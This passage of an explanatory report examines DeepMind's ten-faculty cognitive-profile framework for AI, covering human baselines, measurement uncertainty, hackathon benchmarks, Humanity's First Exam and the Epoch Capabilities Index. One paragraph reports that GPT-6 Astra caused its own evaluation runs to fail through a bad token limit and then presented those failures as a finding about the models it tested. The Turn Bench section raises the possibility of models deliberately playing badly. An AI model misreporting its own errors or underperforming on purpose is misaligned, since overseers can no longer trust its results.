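$$f(n,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^n\left(Z\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of faculties, $\rho$ is the correlation between each pair, $Z$ is a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that such a number is below $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $Z$.

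Data on real people suggest that the correlation between tests is somewhat below 0.5, at least for short ones. In *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, Iverson and Karr (2021) analysed the scores of 730 healthy American adults on five tests, including tests of working memory, attention and cognitive flexibility. Only 11.9% scored at or above the 50th percentile on all five, which matches what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.35. For a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 16.7%. Among adults with at least 16 years of education, only 17.8% reached the 50th percentile on all five. The correlations among four cognitive tests in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* were similar, at 0.30 to 0.41.

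A faculty score based on many tasks would be less noisy than a score from one short test, so the ten faculties might correlate more strongly than this. The table shows what follows from three possible correlations.

| Correlation between faculties | People above the median in all ten | Percentile a system needs in every faculty to match half of people in all ten | People who beat a system at the 99th percentile in at least one faculty |
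|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 93 | 10% |
| 0.35 | about 1 in 21 | 89 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 86 | 7% |

If a system is just above the median in all ten faculties, and people's scores in any two faculties correlate at 0.5, then about 1 person in 11 is worse than the system in every faculty and about 1 in 11 is better in every faculty. The other 9 in 11 are better at some things and worse at others. To match half of all people in every faculty, the system would have to reach about the 86th percentile in each. The paper's description of the third pattern is more accurate, since a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty does match over 90% of people in all ten.

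Most people would fit the paper's first pattern. Among Iverson and Karr's healthy adults, 88% did, even though they took only five tests. Their low scores were not always close to the median, since 62.3% had at least one score at or below the 25th percentile. Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025) found almost the same figure, 62.4%, among 1,269 healthy children and adolescents in *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*.

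These researchers publish how often healthy people get each number of low scores, so that clinicians don't diagnose an impairment from just one. AI evaluators could publish the same figures for their human sample. The invented system has one faculty below the 25th percentile, and that result would be more informative if readers knew what share of the sample also has at least one score that low.

### Three sources of uncertainty

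Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in every estimate so that readers can tell which differences are meaningful. They name three main sources of uncertainty besides sampling error in the human group: task quality, construct validity, and random variation between runs.

**Task quality** includes how well the evaluators write the prompts and how varied the tasks are. Tan and colleagues tried many prompts before their main experiment and found that the best one depended on the model's family and size. Detailed prompts that helped larger models often hurt smaller ones, so the researchers used one simple prompt for all the models. This is fair in one sense, but it may understate what some of the models can do.

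Using too narrow a mix of tasks can matter even more. In the invented memory example, leaving out the postponed tasks would move the system from the 74th percentile to the 93rd, while leaving out factual recall would move it to the 28th. The plausible range of 65 to 82 did not include this uncertainty because it came only from repeating the same three tasks. Evaluators can estimate the effect by recalculating the score with each task left out in turn. If the score changes this much, they need more tasks before they can draw useful conclusions about memory as a whole.

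**Construct validity** is harder to express as a range, because neither a larger sample nor more runs can correct a task that measures the wrong thing. One partial check is to test for measurement invariance, meaning that the test works in the same way for people and models. In the kind of model Sühr and colleagues discuss, a test taker's score on item $i$ is

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

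where $\xi$ is the ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on it, $\tau_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Researchers estimate these values separately for people and for models. A weak form of invariance requires only $\lambda_i$ to be the same in both groups. That isn't enough for a percentile, because the baselines could still differ. For example, if a text format costs every model ten points regardless of its memory, all of them would rank too low among people, even if the test compared one model with another correctly.

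**Random variation between runs** occurs because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, in 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should in theory make them always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

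Scores on single tasks vary far more between runs than averages over hundreds of tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration. This matters for faculties such as planning, where good tasks are long and evaluators may have only a few. If a system has an even chance on each of 20 tasks, its score from one run has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Averaging five runs reduces that to 5 points. Even then, if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a lucky 5 points could lift a system from the 50th percentile to the 69th.

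Evaluators also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If people get one attempt at each task, the fair comparison is with the agent's average.

People's scores also contain random variation. If evaluators average a system's scores over many runs but test each person only once, this noise spreads out the human scores and moves the system's percentile towards the 50th. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in human scores, a system whose ability is at the 99th percentile would appear at about the 98th and would not fit the third pattern.

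Uncertainty also accumulates when a claim covers all ten faculties. Suppose a system is at the 60th percentile in every faculty, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 points. Each estimate has about a 95% chance of being above the median, but the chance that all ten are is only 61%. Evaluators would therefore wrongly report a weakness nearly four times in ten. They should publish the probability that the system is above the median in every faculty alongside the profile, rather than just check whether all ten estimates are.

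## Attempts to build the missing tests

These calculations require suitable tests, and Burnell and colleagues think several faculties have few good ones. Google DeepMind asked the public to help write them through a hackathon that opened the day it announced the framework. In November 2026, some of the same researchers released a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how reliably models answer easy questions.

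### The Kaggle hackathon

The hackathon had five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly chose these because they saw the largest gap in existing tests there. The paper names four of them as gaps, but not executive functions. Generation, reasoning and most kinds of memory had no track, although the paper doesn't describe them as well covered, so even excellent winners in all five tracks would not have completed the set of tests.

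Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April and try them on a range of leading models through Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. A month is enough to write a test and run it on some models, but not to recruit and test a representative sample of adults. The hackathon could therefore realistically supply only tasks for the first stage of the protocol, and someone would still have to collect the human scores.

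A public contest also conflicts somewhat with the requirement to keep test items private. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk at its 2026 European conference, the speaker, Kang, described open-source results as part of the purpose of Kaggle's approach, because people outside the contest can then use the work. Entrants could do both by publishing their code and a few sample items while keeping the scored items private.

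Burnell and Kelly promised the results for 1 June. An official list of winners and the number of entries are hard to find. zxsimon reports winning a track prize for executive functions with Turn Bench. According to an opinion article on nocode.tech, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. This second-hand report still needs confirmation from Google or Eros GenAI.

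### Turn Bench

zxsimon and a partner, Bill, built Turn Bench out of short turn-based games. A big strategy game such as StarCraft also demands planning and flexibility, but a player can lose it for many reasons. zxsimon wanted simple rules, little advantage for skilled players, one clear winning strategy, and a close link between that strategy and the ability under test. The model was the chess puzzle, which tests a single tactic, whereas a whole game of chess tests everything at once.

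In the Farm Games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources and working on a farm, which takes several turns to build and then produces resources by itself. As an invented example, suppose gathering brings in 2 units a turn, and a farm takes 5 turns to build and then adds 5 units a turn. With 20 turns left, building the farm and then gathering yields 105 units, while gathering the whole time yields 40. With 6 turns left, building first yields 7 units and gathering the whole time yields 12. All four variants of the game change the goal partway through, so a plan that was right at the start may become wrong.

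Some models reasoned badly at the start and never recovered, while others noticed the new goal but kept to the old plan. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. zxsimon attributes such failures to the sunk cost fallacy, or to an inability to commit to a plan. Haiku's failure could also be explained in terms of monitoring and control, which Burnell and colleagues both class as metacognition. Haiku detected its error but did not act on it, which looks like good monitoring and poor control, though the game result alone isn't enough to tell which faculty failed.

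The Battle Games are simplified Pokémon battles. Each side has three creatures, and some types of creature do better than others against a given opponent. The game doesn't reveal these match-ups, so the player must discover them by fighting. The four variants change either the match-ups or the opponent's pattern of play. In one game, Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on turn 3 but then tried its other creatures again to confirm that they were worse. It committed to its choice around turn 13, and when the match-ups reversed at that point, it did not look for a new one.

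Each of the eight variants has 100 scenarios, so fully evaluating one model takes 800 games, some lasting 20 turns or more. The games took a lot of computation because the models wrote paragraphs of reasoning each turn and, as far as zxsimon could tell, Kaggle's software made them reprocess the whole history on every turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a 20-turn game requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20.

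To save money, zxsimon ended games early when the model could no longer win. A farm game also counted as won as soon as the model switched to the right strategy, since models that switched almost always went on to win. This shortcut is sensible, but it means the score measures whether a model changes its plan and not whether it sticks to the new one, even though keeping to a goal is also an executive function.

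Turn Bench partly meets the framework's criteria. Its games are varied, and a model can't win them by recalling facts, but they don't isolate one ability. zxsimon blames Qwen3-30B's loss on working memory as well as inflexibility, and discovering hidden match-ups is also a form of learning. Anyone can play the games online, so a future model might learn from public discussion that the rules change midway. New scenarios wouldn't fix this, because the model would still expect a change.

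The human check of the Battle Games is much too small. All five people who tried the games found them easy, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be statistically compatible with only 55% of adults finding them easy. If nearly all adults do find them easy, a model that won every game would only tie with much of the human sample, so the games could reveal a serious weakness but not whether a system is average or exceptional.

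zxsimon has two larger doubts. One is whether models try their best. A model might play badly to entertain the user, and some people report better answers from prompts with dire threats in them. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the ability, and zxsimon would prefer to test with many prompts and report the range of results.

The other doubt is whether the scores predict anything outside the games. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking tests of human ability to success at work, but there is little such evidence for language models. zxsimon argues that a good test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and that "Turn Bench achieves neither". This is a serious limitation for a test meant to serve the framework, because the framework's central hypothesis is about performance on real tasks.

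### Shift schedules and a metacognition score

In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian describes another entry in the executive functions track, in which models assign employees to shifts. The optimization software OR-Tools computes the best possible schedule, and the model's schedule is scored against it from 0 to 100. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots. The average score across all the models Lothian tested fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

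| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of these four models but the second-highest score on the large problems. Its score fell 6 points from the medium problems to the large ones, while GPT-5.4's fell 54.

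Lothian's design deals with contamination better than Turn Bench does, because a program can generate new problems indefinitely and compute the right answers, so the organizers have no fixed list of answers to protect. The large problems may not test planning alone, because a model has to fill 3,360 slots while keeping track of who is already working, and it could score badly because it lost its place. Comparing models with people would also be awkward, since few volunteers would fill in a schedule of that size by hand. If they or the models could use OR-Tools, the test would no longer measure planning.

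*Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026) tested seven models on 100 items, three times each, for the metacognition track. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and Gemma 3 27B last with 0.30. If all seven models were equally good, differences this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. That result concerns the group as a whole, so it doesn't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better than GPT-5.4, which came second with 0.53.

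Without a human baseline for either test, evaluators can't put these scores and Lothian's side by side in a profile.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly (2026) announced Google DeepMind's own benchmark on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam*. In a technical report with the same main title, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do but not how often it fails at simple ones. One of their questions shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

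The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one seed question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on every repeated attempt, which means 16 correct answers when each prompt is attempted four times.

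This rule separates models with similar single-attempt scores. The top five of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but under the stricter rule they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. Its score was still the highest on 4 December, when Rojas (2026) noted in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model was in first place. The weakest of 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 18.6% of the families.

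The best models' errors are concentrated in certain families. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 61%, of the families, and the top five did much better than that. All five could answer the questions in the families they failed, since each reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough.

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Misjudging a position, direction or path makes up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. The share of visual mistakes is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. But if all the visual mistakes came from those prompts, a prompt with an image still produced wrong answers about twice as often as one without. Kelly and colleagues found that extra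 reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong, so these scores don't show how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This probably also puts those five at a disadvantage against newer models that weren't used in the selection, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the apparent progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from the selection.

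Kelly and colleagues expect perfect consistency on tasks this simple, but people make mistakes. Someone who is right 98% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, would give 16 right answers in a row only 72% of the time. A score of 92.4% could therefore be above or below the human median. To find out, evaluators would have to give people the same repeated questions and score them under the same rule.

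Kelly announced both the exam and the framework, and Burnell worked on both. But the exam's technical report doesn't mention the framework in its abstract, introduction or account of its categories. The categories came from AI mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit. The researchers expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, 20 of which remain in the exam. Some of these skills fit DeepMind's faculties fairly well. For example, following an instruction that goes against a model's natural output resembles inhibitory control. Reasoning by analogy, which the framework lists under reasoning, was one of the 23 skills but has no questions in the final exam.

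Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system. Single questions also can't show whether a system improves with feedback or remembers something a week later, so the exam does little to fill the gap in tests of learning.

The exam does follow the framework's advice on contamination, though. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private and has published the other 112. It is also asking the public for contributions again. Until 15 December, people can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, for a share of $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise. Rojas expects the winning questions to help shape later versions of the exam. A single question is much easier to contribute than a whole benchmark, but a collection of known failures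 won't cover a faculty systematically.

### Use of the framework so far

It is uncertain whether anyone had published a full ten-faculty profile of a real system by early December 2026. The three hackathon entries and Humanity's First Exam fall far short of one. Each entry addresses a single faculty, and Humanity's First Exam reports the share of families passed, not a position on the human range.

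Other researchers have borrowed parts of the framework. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a language model's replies calm when a user provokes or flatters it. A small model rates the intensity and hostility of each message. The software then applies fixed rules to those ratings and a measure of repetition to choose an instruction for the main model, such as "respond to the evidence and ignore the emotional charge". Sharma ran four leading models with and without the software and had each of the four judge all the replies. The judges rated the replies calmer with the software in 15 of the 16 combinations of writer and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13.

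Sharma compares the software with the ten faculties and claims measured evidence for two and behavioural evidence for a third. The software relies on the underlying model for the other seven. Sharma cites Burnell and colleagues as the reason for keeping the provoking messages private. The experiment compares the same model with and without the software, so it can't place either version on the human range. Sharma also describes the problem as one of propensity, not capability, and the framework deliberately excludes propensities. A model that stays calm more often with the software may already have been able to stay calm without it.

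## A profile or a single score

A ten-faculty profile takes far more testing than one overall score. The main reason to produce the profile anyway is that an average can hide a severe weakness. A system that is excellent in nine faculties but has a very poor memory can have the same average as one at the 86th percentile in all ten. A business could probably give the second system a month-long project, but the first would soon lose track of what it had done.

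### Jagged abilities

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this kind of unevenness jaggedness. Leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. Morris and colleagues, all of Google DeepMind, propose profiles and metrics of jaggedness, which they expect to help with safety, governance and usability as well as measuring progress. Burnell is a co-author, and the framework cites the paper when introducing cognitive profiles.

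*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why jaggedness is a problem for users. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. If users can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong, they have to check them all, however good the model is on average. Ten faculty scores would only partly solve this, because each is an average and can hide gaps like the one between GPT-6 Astra's grid recognition and its counting. Evaluators would need to publish results for the narrower abilities too.

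The gaps may also be getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost an AGI, defined there as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick finds that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. However, the best models still failed some families of easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

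### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a single-number index of AI capability and also tests models on work done by its own staff. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied at the top of the index. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

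In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score on a task is the share of Epoch AI's criteria for judging an employee's work on that task that the model's output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a token limit for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

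In the earlier round, in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65% and were only two points apart on the index. The index was therefore a good guide to how that pair compared, though not to how the November pair did. The November result shows that two systems with nearly the same overall score can differ a good deal in useful work. The test did not include a cognitive profile, so it doesn't show whether one would have predicted the gap.

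### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The case for a single number is stronger than the example of the two averages suggests. Leading models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, and researchers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, which makes the models hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

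Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

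The method can compare two models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0, and a newer model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. The newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If the latest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 4, which puts it four units above the old model.

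In practice, the slopes are unknown too, and no set of values matches every score exactly. Ho and colleagues used software to find the values that best matched 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Epoch AI has since expanded the set to 41 benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks.

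The single capability number fits the data well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models, though it was calculated partly from those scores. Time horizons provide a better check. They measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

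### What one number is good for

A single score makes trends easier to see than ten separate scores, each from tests that need regular replacement. For example, according to Epoch AI, the best models gained 14 points a year on the index after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 a year.

A single score is also more precise than a profile for the same amount of testing. If evaluators can run 1,000 items, an overall score uses all of them, while each of the ten faculties gets only 100. For a system that gets about half the items right, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the overall score and 5 points for each faculty. A single score also leaves a developer less room to advertise only its best result.

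Google DeepMind evidently sees some value in this approach. It funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors work there. One of them, Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote the paper on jaggedness. DeepMind also tracks its own progress with an internal capability index. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the index had risen at a steady rate.

But the ECI isn't scaled against human performance, so it can't show whether a system has reached the human range in anything. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double that benchmark's influence on the score. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

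Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would pick the weaker model for software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, GPT-6.2 Astra likewise came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

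### The general factor in AI scores

A single score summarizes a model's abilities as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which reduces many scores to a few underlying dimensions, and often find a general factor like the one in human intelligence tests.

Early studies found different numbers of dimensions. In 2023, Burnell and co-authors analysed 29 language models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension accounted for the most shared variation, 33%, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor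 for knowledge, reading and writing. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because three correlated factors can share a general factor.

Later studies mostly support one dominant factor. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for a general factor in existing benchmarks before presenting their own neuropsychological tests.

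| Analysis | Sample | Method | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal component analysis | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | The WILD dataset, which spans many benchmarks | Principal component analysis | Almost 70% |
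| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the methods, models and benchmarks differ. Some probably also overstate how strongly abilities correlate. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so analyzing old and new models together raises the correlations, just as testing six-year-olds together with adults would. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73.

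To correct for later models being better, Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The main factor still accounted for 77% of the variation, so most of that factor does not come from models improving over time.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. When models are grouped by period, the factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks falls from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% after September 2024. But the last period has only four models, too few to establish a change. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing set, the share was still 93% once all of them were included.

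Krakauer also found that, after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and interpreted this as specialization beneath general ability. However, when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming.

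Other studies also find patterns that a single factor doesn't explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but reports additional links between tests with similar content, such as mathematics. In Epoch AI's analysis, a borderline second component distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

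Small differences in an overall score may be meaningless even when there is a strong general factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

The cause of the general factor is unsettled. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a contingent world, though, models could be weak at any ability developers had not worked on, and those weaknesses would be hard to predict from the general factor.

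Most of these analyses also use popular benchmarks, which leave out much of attention, learning and social cognition. Haznitrama and colleagues see the strong general factor partly as a sign that existing benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. The factor may therefore reflect which tests people have built more than it reflects all ten faculties.

### Why a general factor does not make a model even

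Factor analysis concerns differences between models. It doesn't show whether any one model is equally good at everything by human standards. Suppose three models have these percentiles on the human range:

| Model | Reasoning | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| B | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 65 |

The two faculties correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. The average of the two scores also ranks the models correctly. Yet every model scores 50 points lower on perception than on reasoning. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it would miss a weakness that all current models share.

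A model's scores can also be uneven relative to those of other models. If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation on every benchmark and the rest is normally distributed and independent, a model's standard scores on two benchmarks will differ by at least one standard deviation about 16% of the time. Some of those differences will be noise, and others will be real strengths and weaknesses. People are uneven too, since most of Iverson and Karr's healthy adults had at least one low score despite the general factor in human abilities.

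### Three ways to summarize a profile

Evaluators who want a headline number can calculate it from the ten percentiles in different ways. The ordinary mean adds them up and divides by ten, much as Hendrycks and colleagues do with the domains in their AGI score. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

$$G=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{10})^{1/10}$$

The minimum is simply the lowest of the ten.

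| Percentiles | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 in all ten | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 95 in eight, 50 in two | 86 | 84 | 50 |
| 95 in nine, 5 in one | 86 | 71 | 5 |
| 70 in all ten | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best choice depends on how real tasks combine the faculties. Suppose each figure were a system's percentage chance of meeting a task's demands on that faculty. If each task used one faculty chosen at random, the first and third systems would both succeed 86% of the time, and the mean would be the right summary. If every task used all ten faculties and the chances were independent, the first system would succeed 22% of the time and the third 3%. The geometric mean would then rank systems correctly, because it increases with the product of the ten chances.

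Real percentiles are not chances of success, and most tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. The geometric mean also penalizes weakness less than one might expect, since the system with a severe weakness still scores slightly higher than one at the 70th percentile in everything.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive at the bottom of the scale. If the weak faculty fell from the 5th percentile to the 1st, the geometric mean would drop from 71 to 60, while the same four-point fall in a strong faculty would lower it by less than half a point. With a human sample of only 100, a faculty measured at the 5th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 2nd to the 11th, which would put the geometric mean between 65 and 77. A system that scored below everyone in one faculty would get zero overall.

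The lowest of the ten faculty scores best fits the framework's central hypothesis, that a serious weakness in any one faculty is likely to matter. But it leaves out the other nine, and random error pulls it down. If a system is truly at the 60th percentile in every faculty and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the lowest estimate will average about 51. Publishing the mean with the lowest faculty score and its margin of error would avoid the worst of these problems.

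### Whether profiles predict performance

A profile is most useful if it helps predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried it on. Burnell and colleagues expect, for instance, that a system that cannot plan would struggle with long tasks, but they have not tested such predictions.

The best evidence so far comes from ADeLe, a method that Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2025. It uses 18 scales, and the team applied it to 15 language models and 63 tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* summarizes how this kind of evaluation works:

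1. Researchers write a rubric for each capability, with levels that describe how much of it a task demands.
2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every test item.
3. Researchers see how a system's success rate falls as the demand rises, and estimate its level on each scale.
4. They rate the demands of a new task and predict whether the system will succeed.

For example, a system might handle tasks that demand a lot of knowledge but fail once a task needs more than moderate planning. Someone could then predict that it would pass a history quiz but fail to organize a conference. Unlike percentiles, these levels depend only on the rubrics and the system's own results.

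ADeLe predicted success on individual items better than methods based on the question's text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This shows that information about several capabilities can help predict performance. It doesn't show that DeepMind's ten faculties are the right ones, or how much less accurate predictions from a single ability score would have been.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the method to propensities. Because a system can have too much or too little of a tendency, the probability of success is a hill instead of a rising curve:

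$$P=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the suitable range, $a$ is how sharply success falls outside that range, and $A$ scales the maximum to 1. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a very cautious system would wrongly take the first and a reckless one the last.

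The researchers tested six families of models, pushing them towards one tendency or its opposite. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the researchers had held back. Adding propensities to capabilities could help less in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote easy questions so that tendencies would matter more than ability.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation* found up to three components above the level expected by chance and used three dimensions to predict scores, though in some cases two, or more than three, did better. This is some support for using a profile of more than one number, but not for using ten in particular.

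A direct test would measure many systems in all ten faculties, then check whether the ten scores predicted success on new jobs better than their average did. If the scores correlated at 0.71, as Krakauer's five benchmarks did after the correction for time, estimating each faculty's separate contribution would take about three times as many systems as it would if the scores were uncorrelated. Adding more variants of the same few models would not help much.

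## How the framework relates to DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind had a scheme for describing progress towards AGI before it proposed cognitive profiles. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorted AI systems into named levels by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 framework. DeepMind researchers still use the levels, so a way to convert a profile into a level would be useful.

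### The levels

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
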